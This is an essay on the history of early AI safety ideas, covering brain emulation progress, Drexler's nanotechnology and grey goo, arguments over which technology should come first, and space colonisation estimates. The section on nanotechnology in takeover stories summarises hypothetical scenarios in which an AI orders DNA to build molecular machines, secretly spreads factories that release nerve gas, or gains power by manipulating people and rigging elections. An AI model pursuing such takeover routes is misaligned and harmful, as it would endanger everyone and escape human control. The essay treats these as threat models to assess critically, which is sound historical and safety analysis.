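*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assessed progress since the roadmap and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The best results are in mapping. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a connectome, or neural wiring diagram, of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, largely because AI now does much of the tracing.

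Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion synapses, but the whole brain is about 500 times larger. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging all of it would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing by hand would cost $7–21 billion. That is $100 to $300 for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so human emulation will have to wait until machines do nearly all the correcting.

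Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, for almost forty years but still cannot emulate the animal faithfully. An electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry. Researchers could fill some of the gaps by recording a living brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once in any species.

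In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, seemed to have overcome some of these obstacles. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain to a simulated body. In the company's video, the simulated fly follows a taste to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more modest system. The team connected existing models of a fly's brain and body, which exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The system uses a handful of neurons in place of the more than a thousand that carry commands from the brain. The signals from this handful steer walking programs that developers had trained to imitate real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The visual system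 runs but has little effect on behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and hunger.

Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a model her team called a digital sphinx. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team connected a simulated worm's brain to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The fly walked even with a worm's brain, so a realistic walk is very weak evidence that the simulated brain controlling it is accurate. Philip Shiu of Eon agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

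The sphinx objection is weaker for feeding and cleaning. In earlier work that didn't include a body, Shiu and colleagues had found that the fly's wiring alone carried signals from the right sense organs to the right motor neurons for both behaviours. A stricter test would put a randomly wired brain in the same body and see which behaviours disappeared.

The body may need to be simulated in more detail than the roadmap assumed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that only the brain and some parts of the body would need simulating. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, in which local circuits outside the brain control much of the fly's behaviour.

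The worst gap for safety is probably the lack of learning in current brain models. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, separates the rules by which neurons pass on signals, which are fairly well known, from the rules by which their connections change over hours and days. Most current models freeze the connections, so they can act for a while but cannot form memories. Measuring how the connections change is difficult because the scanning methods destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot look at the same synapse twice. The memo also notes that antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect learning or emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore wake up as the right person and gradually become someone else, as people sometimes do after years on a drug. Its makers could check its values on the first day and still be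 wrong about them a month later, which undermines the main reason for wanting emulation first.

The same author thinks emulation is very unlikely to arrive before human-level AI, and would probably take at least another year even with a superintelligence's help. Running one emulation at normal speed might need about 20,000 advanced AI chips. If so, all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations. That is too few to do the world's safety research, although 5,000 good researchers would be a large addition to the field.

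Large brain-simulation projects have disappointed before. Blue Brain, which began in 2005, aimed to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion. The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. In November 2026 Stanford announced a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is a few decades away. By comparison, language models went from writing fluent paragraphs to doing research mathematics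 in six years.

### What the idea was good for

Emulation interested AI safety researchers because it might have arrived before other forms of advanced AI, but those developed faster. AI companies did not need a map of the brain, so they had little reason to wait for one. The concern that emulation research would speed up AI now carries little weight too. An appendix to the 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by about a day. The estimate is rough, and the memo's author says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, mostly wrote the appendices.

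One of Moravec's less famous suggestions came closer to how AI developed. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he offered readers who disliked the idea of surgery a portable computer that watches someone for most of their life, learns to predict everything they do and takes over when they die. He expected it to fool their friends on the telephone. Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation, because it copies what a person does without reproducing the causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. Language models have learned in roughly this way from the writing of millions of people. They picked up a good deal of human morality, which is part of what the emulation strategy was meant to achieve. But a model that imitates good values in familiar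 situations gives weaker evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones than a working copy of a good person would.

Hanson wrongly assumed that AI would be harder than uploading, but his economic analysis of uploaded workers also applies to AI models. Both are expensive to train once and cheap to copy, compete with people for wages, and are targets for thieves. He also asked in 1994 what would become of "one man, one vote" when a voter can make copies. Shulman and Bostrom returned to that question in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which considers what people would owe to minds that can multiply quickly. Interest in the moral status of machines also had sources other than uploading. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces it to science fiction, animal ethics and law as well as transhumanism, and notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam was writing about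 the "civil rights of robots" in 1964.

Emulation was a productive way to frame these questions about copies. It was also useful for thinking about which technology should come first, a question governments and companies now face whenever they consider slowing one kind of AI research and funding another. It was a poor guide to what the first capable machines would be like, but it probably distorted the research agenda only slightly, because so few people worked on emulation and many of those who studied it for safety reasons doubted that they should speed it up. Some of the effort spent planning for trustworthy digital people could have gone into machines that weren't copies of humans, but SIAI was already working on those, and neuroscientists have since produced better maps of the fly brain.

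## Molecular nanotechnology as a danger and as a model for AI risk

In 2000 Yudkowsky, SIAI's founder, expected nanotechnology in about 2010 and, at the rate of progress at the time, uploading in about 2040. He didn't think people could wait for uploading, because he thought weapons made with nanotechnology would destroy the world unless something else came first. The idea of such weapons goes back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. It gave Yudkowsky a deadline for building AI, and gave early AI safety a detailed picture of how a technology might kill everyone.

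### A copy every thousand seconds

Drexler's central machine, the assembler, is a box supporting a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description. A device behind the box reads a tape of molecules and triggers the arm's movements, while conveyors bring raw material. The arm moves each group of atoms into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler expected that the arm could move back and forth about fifty million times as quickly as a human arm, because it would be about fifty million times shorter.

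An assembler with enough extra parts can build another assembler. Drexler allowed for several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, which came to fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

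Each copy makes copies too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into 2^36, or about 69 billion. The original machine alone would make only 36 copies in that time. If the machines are mostly carbon, together they weigh little more than a milligram after ten hours. After another eight hours or so they would weigh more than a tonne, and about twenty hours after that they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler pointed out that the bottle of chemicals they were floating in would run dry long before then.

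Grey goo, which appears in a later chapter, would have to find its own energy and digest whatever it meets, unlike the replicator in the bottle, which lives on chemicals that people supply. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could reduce the living world to dust within days. He chose the name to make a point about value. Replicators that wiped out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass", and superior only in the sense that they had won. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates ability from worth in much the same way, although no citation shows that he took the distinction from Drexler.

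### Laboratories, shields and leaders

Freitas and Merkle credit *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for self-copying machines of molecular size. One safeguard was a sealed laboratory, where researchers could experiment freely without asking a committee. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why Drexler thought it would contain the machines. A large nanotechnology laboratory fits in a few cubic microns. A wall one centimetre thick is ten thousand times as wide as a one-micron machine, which is equivalent to a wall about 17 kilometres thick for a person. A small electric spark could also burn everything inside instantly.

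Drexler's laboratory was meant to let out information but not matter. That is a sensible precaution against a machine that does harm by consuming matter, but it would not stop a superhuman mind from doing harm through the advice it gives, which was Vinge's objection to confining one. Drexler's confidence that dangerous machines could be locked up seems reasonable for the molecular machines he knew best, but much less so for AI.

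Drexler also proposed active shields, defensive machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the whole biosphere. The shields would have to be in place before anyone released the replicators, so he wanted a responsible group, by which he meant cooperating democracies, to develop assemblers first and use its lead to prepare the defence.

### Outrunning nanotechnology

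Yudkowsky wrote in his 2000 plan that he had been living with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, and that he hoped to become "the Drexler of transhuman AI". To decide what to work on, he estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had printed in 1995, and moved it to 2010 or earlier after reports of new research and large investments. His estimate for AI was 2020. He concluded that AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology unless someone sped it up, which he thought money and effort could do fairly easily.

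In a 1999 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky had given his most realistic estimates as a nanotechnological war before 2015 and a self-improving AI in 2020, and he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving. The plan gives no year for the war but describes a rapid descent into nuclear or nanotechnological war once nanotechnology exists. Yudkowsky admitted that he found the details hard to picture. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of what people could do with it at each stage.

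Yudkowsky cited papers that had convinced him, including one by the physicist Mark Gubrud that is in the Foresight Institute's archives. Gubrud feared that assemblers would set off an arms race, and thought that agreements to prevent one would need unprecedented restraint and could easily collapse. He concluded that the world would eventually need an integrated system of international security. Yudkowsky accepted the danger but left out this political remedy. One of his rules for steering the future was "Don't meddle", by which he meant that people should not get sidetracked into problems of politics or sociology.

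The deadline also made him less cautious about AI. He wrote that nobody could "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got. He argued that people who preferred uploads to AI should not obstruct AI research, because a quarrel would delay both and make war more likely. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested survival stations in space, but he thought the best precaution was to design a seed AI in advance and run it by brute force once nanotechnology produced fast enough computers. That would have meant switching on an untested program during an emergency, on hardware far more powerful than any used before.

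Eight years later, Yudkowsky recalled deciding "to run full steam ahead on AI", which he had already been planning to do, but now for "a different reason". Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology gave him a deadline for a project he already had, and an argument for accepting risks that he might otherwise have examined sooner.

### Giving it up

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from the same books. In 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and got a partial copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which alarmed him. He then read Moravec's *Robot* and reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. He remembered feeling calm after reading Drexler in the 1980s, because the future seemed to be under control. Now he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of the book's long section on dangers.

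In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share a dangerous ability to copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large installations, but he expected small groups to be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He rejected Drexler's shield because it could attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much like an autoimmune disease. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", in which people stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

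Joy's main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty banning them. The example is less encouraging than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Joy accepted that compliance would be even harder to check for technologies with large commercial markets, and that checking it would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

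Freitas and Merkle replied that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous, because attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible people who would otherwise be building defences. This is a good argument against a ban that only responsible people obey, but it assumes that responsible groups would prioritise defence and that an effective defence is possible.

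Joy's essay reached people whom Drexler had not. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

### How fast could goo grow?

Robert Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first serious attempt to work out in detail what would limit runaway replicators, in the month Joy's essay appeared. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated that if nothing else slowed them down, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds could convert the Earth's living matter in about two hours. Travel between continents would take longer, but an attacker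 could avoid this delay by releasing replicators in many places at once.

Heat is a harder limit for the replicators to avoid. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of diamond-like material would typically release about 100 megajoules. As the replicators multiply, they warm the planet, and above a certain temperature they boil or burn their own food supply. Once they reach the highest temperature they can tolerate, they can't add new material any faster. The next doubling requires twice as much material, so it takes twice as long as the one before, and growth is no longer exponential.

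Freitas worked through a case in which replicators raise the average temperature of the Earth's surface to 27°C, about 19 degrees above normal in his model. They reach this limit after converting only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. A swarm that warmed the planet by only 4°C, to escape notice, would need about 20 months. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect an outbreak early enough for defenders to act.

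Hal Finney, the programmer from the Extropians' list, read the paper within weeks. He was grateful for real numbers in a debate that had mostly lacked them, but he doubted the conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) pointed out that the time available depends almost entirely on how much heat the machines waste. The table applies Freitas's method to other values at the same temperature of 27°C.

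| Heat released per kilogram built | Time to finish once heat limits growth |
|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | About 7 months |
| 10 megajoules | About 3 weeks |
| 1 megajoule | About 2 days |
| 0.1 megajoules | About 6 hours |

Freitas had assumed that advanced nanomachines would be less efficient than plants, which use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. Freitas answered that early designs would probably be inefficient, particularly if they had to digest every sort of living thing.

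Finney also objected that noticing an outbreak does not stop it. The defensive shield that Freitas described would need about 10^21 microscopic robots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built the shield.

Yudkowsky agreed with Finney the next day and added that the years before grey goo were also a worry, because the first weapons to matter would be things like diamond jet fighters, followed by enormous numbers of nuclear weapons. He also thought Freitas had imagined attackers who were too passive. In his analogy, an engineer who studied only a computer's transistors might wrongly conclude that the internet was secure because the computer almost never accepts a wrong password.

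Yudkowsky was surprisingly relaxed about policy. He opposed calling for an international moratorium because it would attract publicity and might lead to a ban on all nanotechnology. He thought the Foresight Institute's voluntary guidelines were good enough for the time being. They ruled out replicators that could operate in a natural environment, and required even those in a vat to receive their instructions by broadcast from outside, so that any that escaped would stop working. When he wrote about policy for Friendly AI in 2001, he modeled it on these guidelines. Voluntary rules suited a field that distrusted governments and had nothing to regulate yet, but they work only if every capable developer chooses to follow them.

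### Would an assembler work?

Chemists had a more basic objection. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, he said, a machine would have to hold every nearby atom. This would take many fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them.

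Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) already do. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler wanted. Drexler said that his designs used mechanical positioning instead of enzymes in solution. Smalley's objection about fingers therefore did not apply to Drexler's designs. His point about enzymes was a good one, because living cells prove that molecular machines can build things but are much weaker evidence that dry machines can build diamond.

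Drexler caused some of the confusion himself. According to notes of a conversation with him published by Open Philanthropy (2015), the standard of proof in *Engines of Creation* was looser than in his later technical book, *Nanosystems*. He had used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading, but said he had not argued that assemblers could be universal in a strong sense. A chemist who took the heading at face value could reasonably think he had argued for this.

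No experiment has settled whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible. Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject, which it calls atomically precise manufacturing, and found no consensus on feasibility and little explicit attention from academics, although researchers were actively doing related work on DNA structures and on microscopes that move single atoms. Yudkowsky's date of 2010 and Drexler's of 2015 both passed without an assembler.

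Drexler himself abandoned the scenario of accidental runaway replication. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful factories don't need machines that can copy themselves using materials from their surroundings. A desktop factory with its parts fixed in place could make the components of another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. The factory would stop without the power, materials and instructions that people supply. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". He and Phoenix still thought that somebody might build runaway replicators on purpose, but they considered other weapons a more pressing danger.

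Some of Drexler's allies suspected a political motive. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post by one of his colleagues at Foresight, reports that Kurzweil thought the change was largely political and that people would still need replicators to fight malicious ones. Finney had complained in 2000 that Foresight seemed to have decided to play down grey goo. But the technical case came long before the bad publicity, since *Nanosystems* had described factories with fixed machinery in 1992. The publicity presumably encouraged Drexler to press that case.

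### Which should come first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly from most to least probable in his view. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and accidental grey goo sixth. He said he meant the order mainly to provoke discussion.

In the paper, Bostrom also generalised Drexler's hope that shields would arrive before the replicators into an idea he called differential technological development. People may be unable to stop a dangerous technology for good, but they can often slow it down and speed up technologies that protect against it. The order in which technologies arrive can then matter more than when each one arrives.

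He applied this to AI and nanotechnology. A superintelligence that worked as intended could help people design defences against nanotechnological weapons, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He therefore thought it would be better to develop superintelligence early. Suppose each technology has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if AI comes first, but only a 64 per cent chance if nanotechnology comes first, because people have to survive both.

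The example leaves out the added risk of hurrying. Suppose that rushing to get AI first raises its risk from 20 to 25 per cent. If nanotechnology would otherwise certainly come first, rushing raises the chance of survival from 64 to 75 per cent. But if there is only a one in ten chance that nanotechnology would otherwise come first, rushing lowers the chance of survival from about 78 to 75 per cent. With these numbers, rushing helps only if that one in ten chance is instead above about 31 per cent. The case for speed thus depended on a forecast about nanotechnology that turned out to be wrong.

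The fear lasted well after 2002. In July 2008, FHI held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks and informally asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table shows some of the median answers.

| Cause | Kills at least a million people | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% |
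| Nuclear war | 30% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 0.5% |

The answers are a useful record of what the field believed, although people who attend such a conference are not typical and may have read the same books. Participants thought nanotechnological weapons, which nobody knew how to build, were five times as likely to cause extinction as nuclear weapons. By then they shared Drexler's view that an accident was a much smaller danger than an attack. They gave AI the same chance of killing everyone as nanotechnological weapons but a lower chance of killing a million people, so they seem to have thought that a major AI disaster was more likely to end in extinction.

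The expectation of danger from nanotechnology distorted the early agenda by making haste with AI look prudent, and the danger did not come. The haste probably did little harm, since SIAI was nowhere near building a seed AI. As with emulation, the question of which technology should come first has lasted better, and it does not depend on believing in molecular assemblers.

### What changes when the replicator is a program

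Early AI safety researchers also adopted other parts of the argument. Drexler had written that we "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers. Bostrom extended this to all existential risks, which he said people could not manage by trial and error. For AI, the point holds for failures that leave nobody able to correct them, but not every failure is of that kind. AI companies have released many systems that misbehaved, and have learned from them. A group that expects no second chance will tend to prefer proof to experiment, as MIRI did, and so learn less from failures that people can survive.

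The growth rate also affects the advantage of moving first, since a small lead is decisive only when growth is extremely fast. If replicators double every 1,000 seconds, a group with a lead of one hour has about twelve times as many as its nearest rival. A lead of one day amounts to 86 doublings, which in practice leaves the group with no rival. If an AI project doubles the quality of its software every six months, a lead of one month makes its software only about 12 per cent better.

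Some early scenarios combined AI with nanotechnology. In the one Yudkowsky used in 2001, the AI would use nanotechnology to quickly turn a modest lead in software into factories and weapons that nobody could match. The expectation that an AI takeover would be fast therefore rested partly on Drexler's calculations. A reader who doubts that assemblers would work can still expect AI to improve quickly, but has less reason to expect sudden changes in the physical world.

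Yudkowsky's belief that attack would beat defence needs less adjustment to apply to AI, because he had supported it with an analogy to computer security. An attacker needs only one weakness and a defender has to cover them all. Attack doesn't always win, though, because a defender who owns the system can search it first and repair what they find. Who wins depends on who has more time and better tools, which is a reason to give defenders early access to new tools.

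### Nanotechnology in takeover stories

As fear of a separate nanotechnological war faded, writers on AI risk came to treat nanotechnology as a tool that an AI would use. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold and e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. It then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a simple molecular machine, which builds better ones until the AI no longer needs physical help from humans. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that secretly spreads tiny factories around the world and has them all produce nerve gas or small hunting robots at the same moment.

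These stories answered the fair question of how a computer program could hurt anyone, but they annoyed some readers who knew about materials. *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who worked in the field, complained that phrases such as "cracks protein folding" set off all the writer's alarms about crackpots. Moving atoms requires overcoming large binding energies, and the equations become extremely hard to solve as the number of particles grows. The writer compared the task to assembling a Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

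The complaint is more persuasive because the writer agreed that AI could be dangerous. A machine cleverer than people could take power by manipulating them, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. Adding nanotechnology makes the story less probable, because both parts then have to be true, and it makes scientists less willing to listen. The writer was nervous about showing such material to colleagues.

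One reply was that nanotechnology was only an example. If an AI has ten independent ways to gain power and each has a 20 per cent chance of working, there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. The arithmetic is correct, but the ways may not be independent. If every new weapon requires months of experiments in a real laboratory, that requirement would delay all ten. The main dispute is probably about how much a very intelligent machine could work out without experiments, and knowing the chemistry isn't enough to resolve it.

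Other replies argued that cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, so physics allows such machines. A biologist answered that cells also show the limits. They assemble chains from a few dozen standard parts, make mistakes at every step and use a lot of energy just to repair themselves. Another commenter quoted a physics professor who said that we already have grey goo and call it bacteria. Since bacteria have not consumed the planet, nanomachines might not either. Defenders of Drexler replied that jet aircraft do things no bird can, and that evolution had never selected for factories.

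Predicting the shape of a protein, a step in Yudkowsky's story that worried the materials scientist, has since become possible for many proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted their shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods do, and researchers now use AI to design proteins that do not occur in nature. Nobody has built an assembler, however, and the later steps in the story still look hard.

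Newer stories tend to use germs instead of nanotechnology. A reader can follow the biological attack in *AI 2027* without having an opinion on *Nanosystems*. A virus already copies itself and spreads from person to person, so as a means of killing people it works about as well in the argument as nanotechnology did, and it is easier to believe. But in the older stories, the machines that killed everyone also provided the AI's factories. An AI that used a virus would still need robots, or surviving people, to run the power stations and make its chips.

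## Space colonisation and the moral weight of extinction

In a 2008 survey, FHI asked respondents how likely human extinction was. The best-known answer in early AI safety to the separate question of how bad extinction would be came from a calculation about stars that Bostrom published in 2003. He used estimates that physicists and engineers had mostly made for other reasons.

### Physicists on the far future

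In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, proposed a way to find aliens who had no interest in contacting us. He reasoned that they would probably be millions of years ahead of us and would have grown until they ran short of matter and energy. An industry that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years, by which time it needs far more energy than a planet receives from its star. Dyson calculated that a civilisation could take apart a planet like Jupiter and spread the material around its star in a shell two or three metres thick. This would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. The shell would hide the star but glow in the infrared, where astronomers could look for it.

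Dyson wrote that he was not predicting this for our own solar system. He later called the idea "a little joke", according to *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), a post on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams.

O'Neill (1974) wrote in *The Colonization of Space* that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient dwellings in space "within the next two decades". His followers in the L5 Society helped turn a US Senate committee against a treaty on the use of the Moon, and the United States never signed it (daviddarling.info, *L5 Society*). But they failed to save the government's research on solar power satellites, which were supposed to give the colonies something to sell.

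Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether life could last for ever. He complained that the few existing papers on the end of the universe read as if their authors were "begging us not to take them seriously". In a universe that expands without end, everything gets colder. Dyson assumed that living things could adapt, so that at half the temperature they would think half as fast on a quarter of the power. Each thought would then use half as much energy. If a certain amount of thinking takes one unit of energy now, half a unit later, then a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds two units. A finite store of energy could therefore support endless thought, at an ever slower pace. Sandberg, later of FHI, discussed the details on the Extropians' list in 1998.

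### From one launch to a whole galaxy

In 1980 Tipler proposed launching a few probes that copy themselves, which would avoid having to build a ship for each of the Milky Way's about 250 billion stars. Freitas and Merkle point out that people often wrongly credit Tipler with the idea, which the computer scientist Michael Arbib had suggested in 1974. In 1979 and 1980 Freitas designed a probe that carries a 443-ton "seed" to the neighbourhood of a giant planet, where robots mine raw materials and build more of the seed. The seed doubles in size about every 54 years until it is a factory large enough to make complete probes, each with its own seed, and launch them at other stars.

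The builders pay only for the first few probes. If the number of probes doubles in each generation, 38 generations produce more than one for every star in the galaxy. Crossing the galaxy takes longer. If each hop is ten light years, the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and each stop takes 500 years, the frontier advances ten light years every 600 years and crosses the galaxy in about 6 million years. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), Tipler allowed 300 million years. That is still short compared with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

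Tipler concluded that we are alone, since a single civilisation that built self-replicating probes would have filled the galaxy by now. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman called this solipsistic in 1983. They also argued that any prudent civilisation would prevent anyone from building such machines, because they might consume the galaxy. This is essentially the grey goo problem that *Engines of Creation* described three years later.

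Barrow and Tipler wrote in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* that our descendants might settle much of the visible universe and begin to affect how it evolves. Life today would then have "cosmic significance because of what future life may someday accomplish". This outlines the argument that Bostrom made 17 years later. Barrow and Tipler also proposed that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will never die out. In their scenario, the universe eventually collapses and life ends up storing all logically possible knowledge. The science writer Martin Gardner called this proposal the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, according to Centauri Dreams' *On John Barrow (1952-2020)* (2020).

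Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism discusses only Tipler's later book, but he certainly knew this one too. *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, a 1999 paper by Ćirković and Bostrom, tested this book's claim that intelligence never dies out. Measurements of exploding stars had just shown that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Distant galaxies will therefore pass permanently out of reach, and the energy left nearby will run out. Ćirković and Bostrom concluded that intelligence cannot last for ever in a single universe of this kind. Life's future now looked finite, though still enormous, unless life could escape to another universe, a possibility they left open.

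### Why the sky looks empty

In *The Great Filter*, a message to the Extropians' list, Hanson (1996) was already arguing with Bostrom about why nobody seems to have colonised space. Hanson's 1998 paper of the same name lists the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads between stars: a suitable star system, something that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled creatures, animals that use tools, and finally the step from where we are now to the stars. None of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced life that completed every step, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks.

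We have been lucky if the hard steps are all behind us, but if one is still ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails, and ours probably will too. Hanson thought that signs of alien life would be bad news, because every early step that proves easy makes a later obstacle more likely. He guessed that most of the filter lies in biology. With eleven difficult steps, each with an average chance of 1 per cent, the odds against getting through all of them are 10^22 to one, which is enough to explain why we see no other civilisations.

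In September 1996, replying to a message that mentioned ruthless AIs and grey goo, Hanson wrote that if the filter lies ahead, people should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters. An empty sky may be a reason to worry about extinction, but it is hardly a reason to worry about AI in particular, because an AI that killed its makers and went on gathering resources, as Omohundro's argument predicts, would spread through space and be as visible as its makers would have been. In Hanson's paper, machine intelligences appear as colonists, and the dangers he names are nuclear war and ecological collapse.

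*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord, weakened even the general warning. Suppose life is equally likely to start easily, giving a million civilisations in each galaxy, or hardly ever, giving none. The average is half a million per galaxy, yet there is an even chance that the sky is empty. Scientists are at least this uncertain about several of the steps towards a civilisation, so an empty sky should not surprise them much and does not need a future disaster to explain it.

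### Counting the lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while space colonisation is delayed. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars that now shine on empty space to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom calculated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, first for simulated people and then for biological ones.

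| Step | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Computing power per star, in operations per second | 10^42 | Not needed |
| Operations per second for one human mind | 10^17 | Not needed |
| People per star | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| People alive at one time | 10^38 | 10^23 |
| Lives lost for each second of delay, if a life lasts a century | About 3 × 10^28 | About 3 × 10^13 |

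Bostrom rounds the figure for simulated lives up to 10^29. Few papers in the field draw so clearly on futurist writing by scientists. The estimate of computing power per star comes from Robert Bradbury's unpublished manuscript about surrounding a star with computers, an idea that combines something like Dyson's shell with Drexler's nanotechnology. For the brain's computing power, Bostrom cites his own 1998 estimate and books by Kurzweil and Moravec.

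Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than colonising space quickly, even though reaching the stars one second earlier would add at least ten trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might delay colonisation by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, and one percentage point of extinction risk loses the same amount in expectation. So utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should accept a delay of ten million years to reduce the risk by one point. Bostrom's figures imply that people can be very picky, contrary to what Yudkowsky had written in 2000.

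The number of people per star cancels out when a delay in colonisation is compared with extinction, because both forfeit the same kind of lives. The answer is ten million years whether each star supports ten billion biological humans or 10^25 simulated minds. The number per star matters only when someone compares extinction with a problem outside the calculation, such as malaria.

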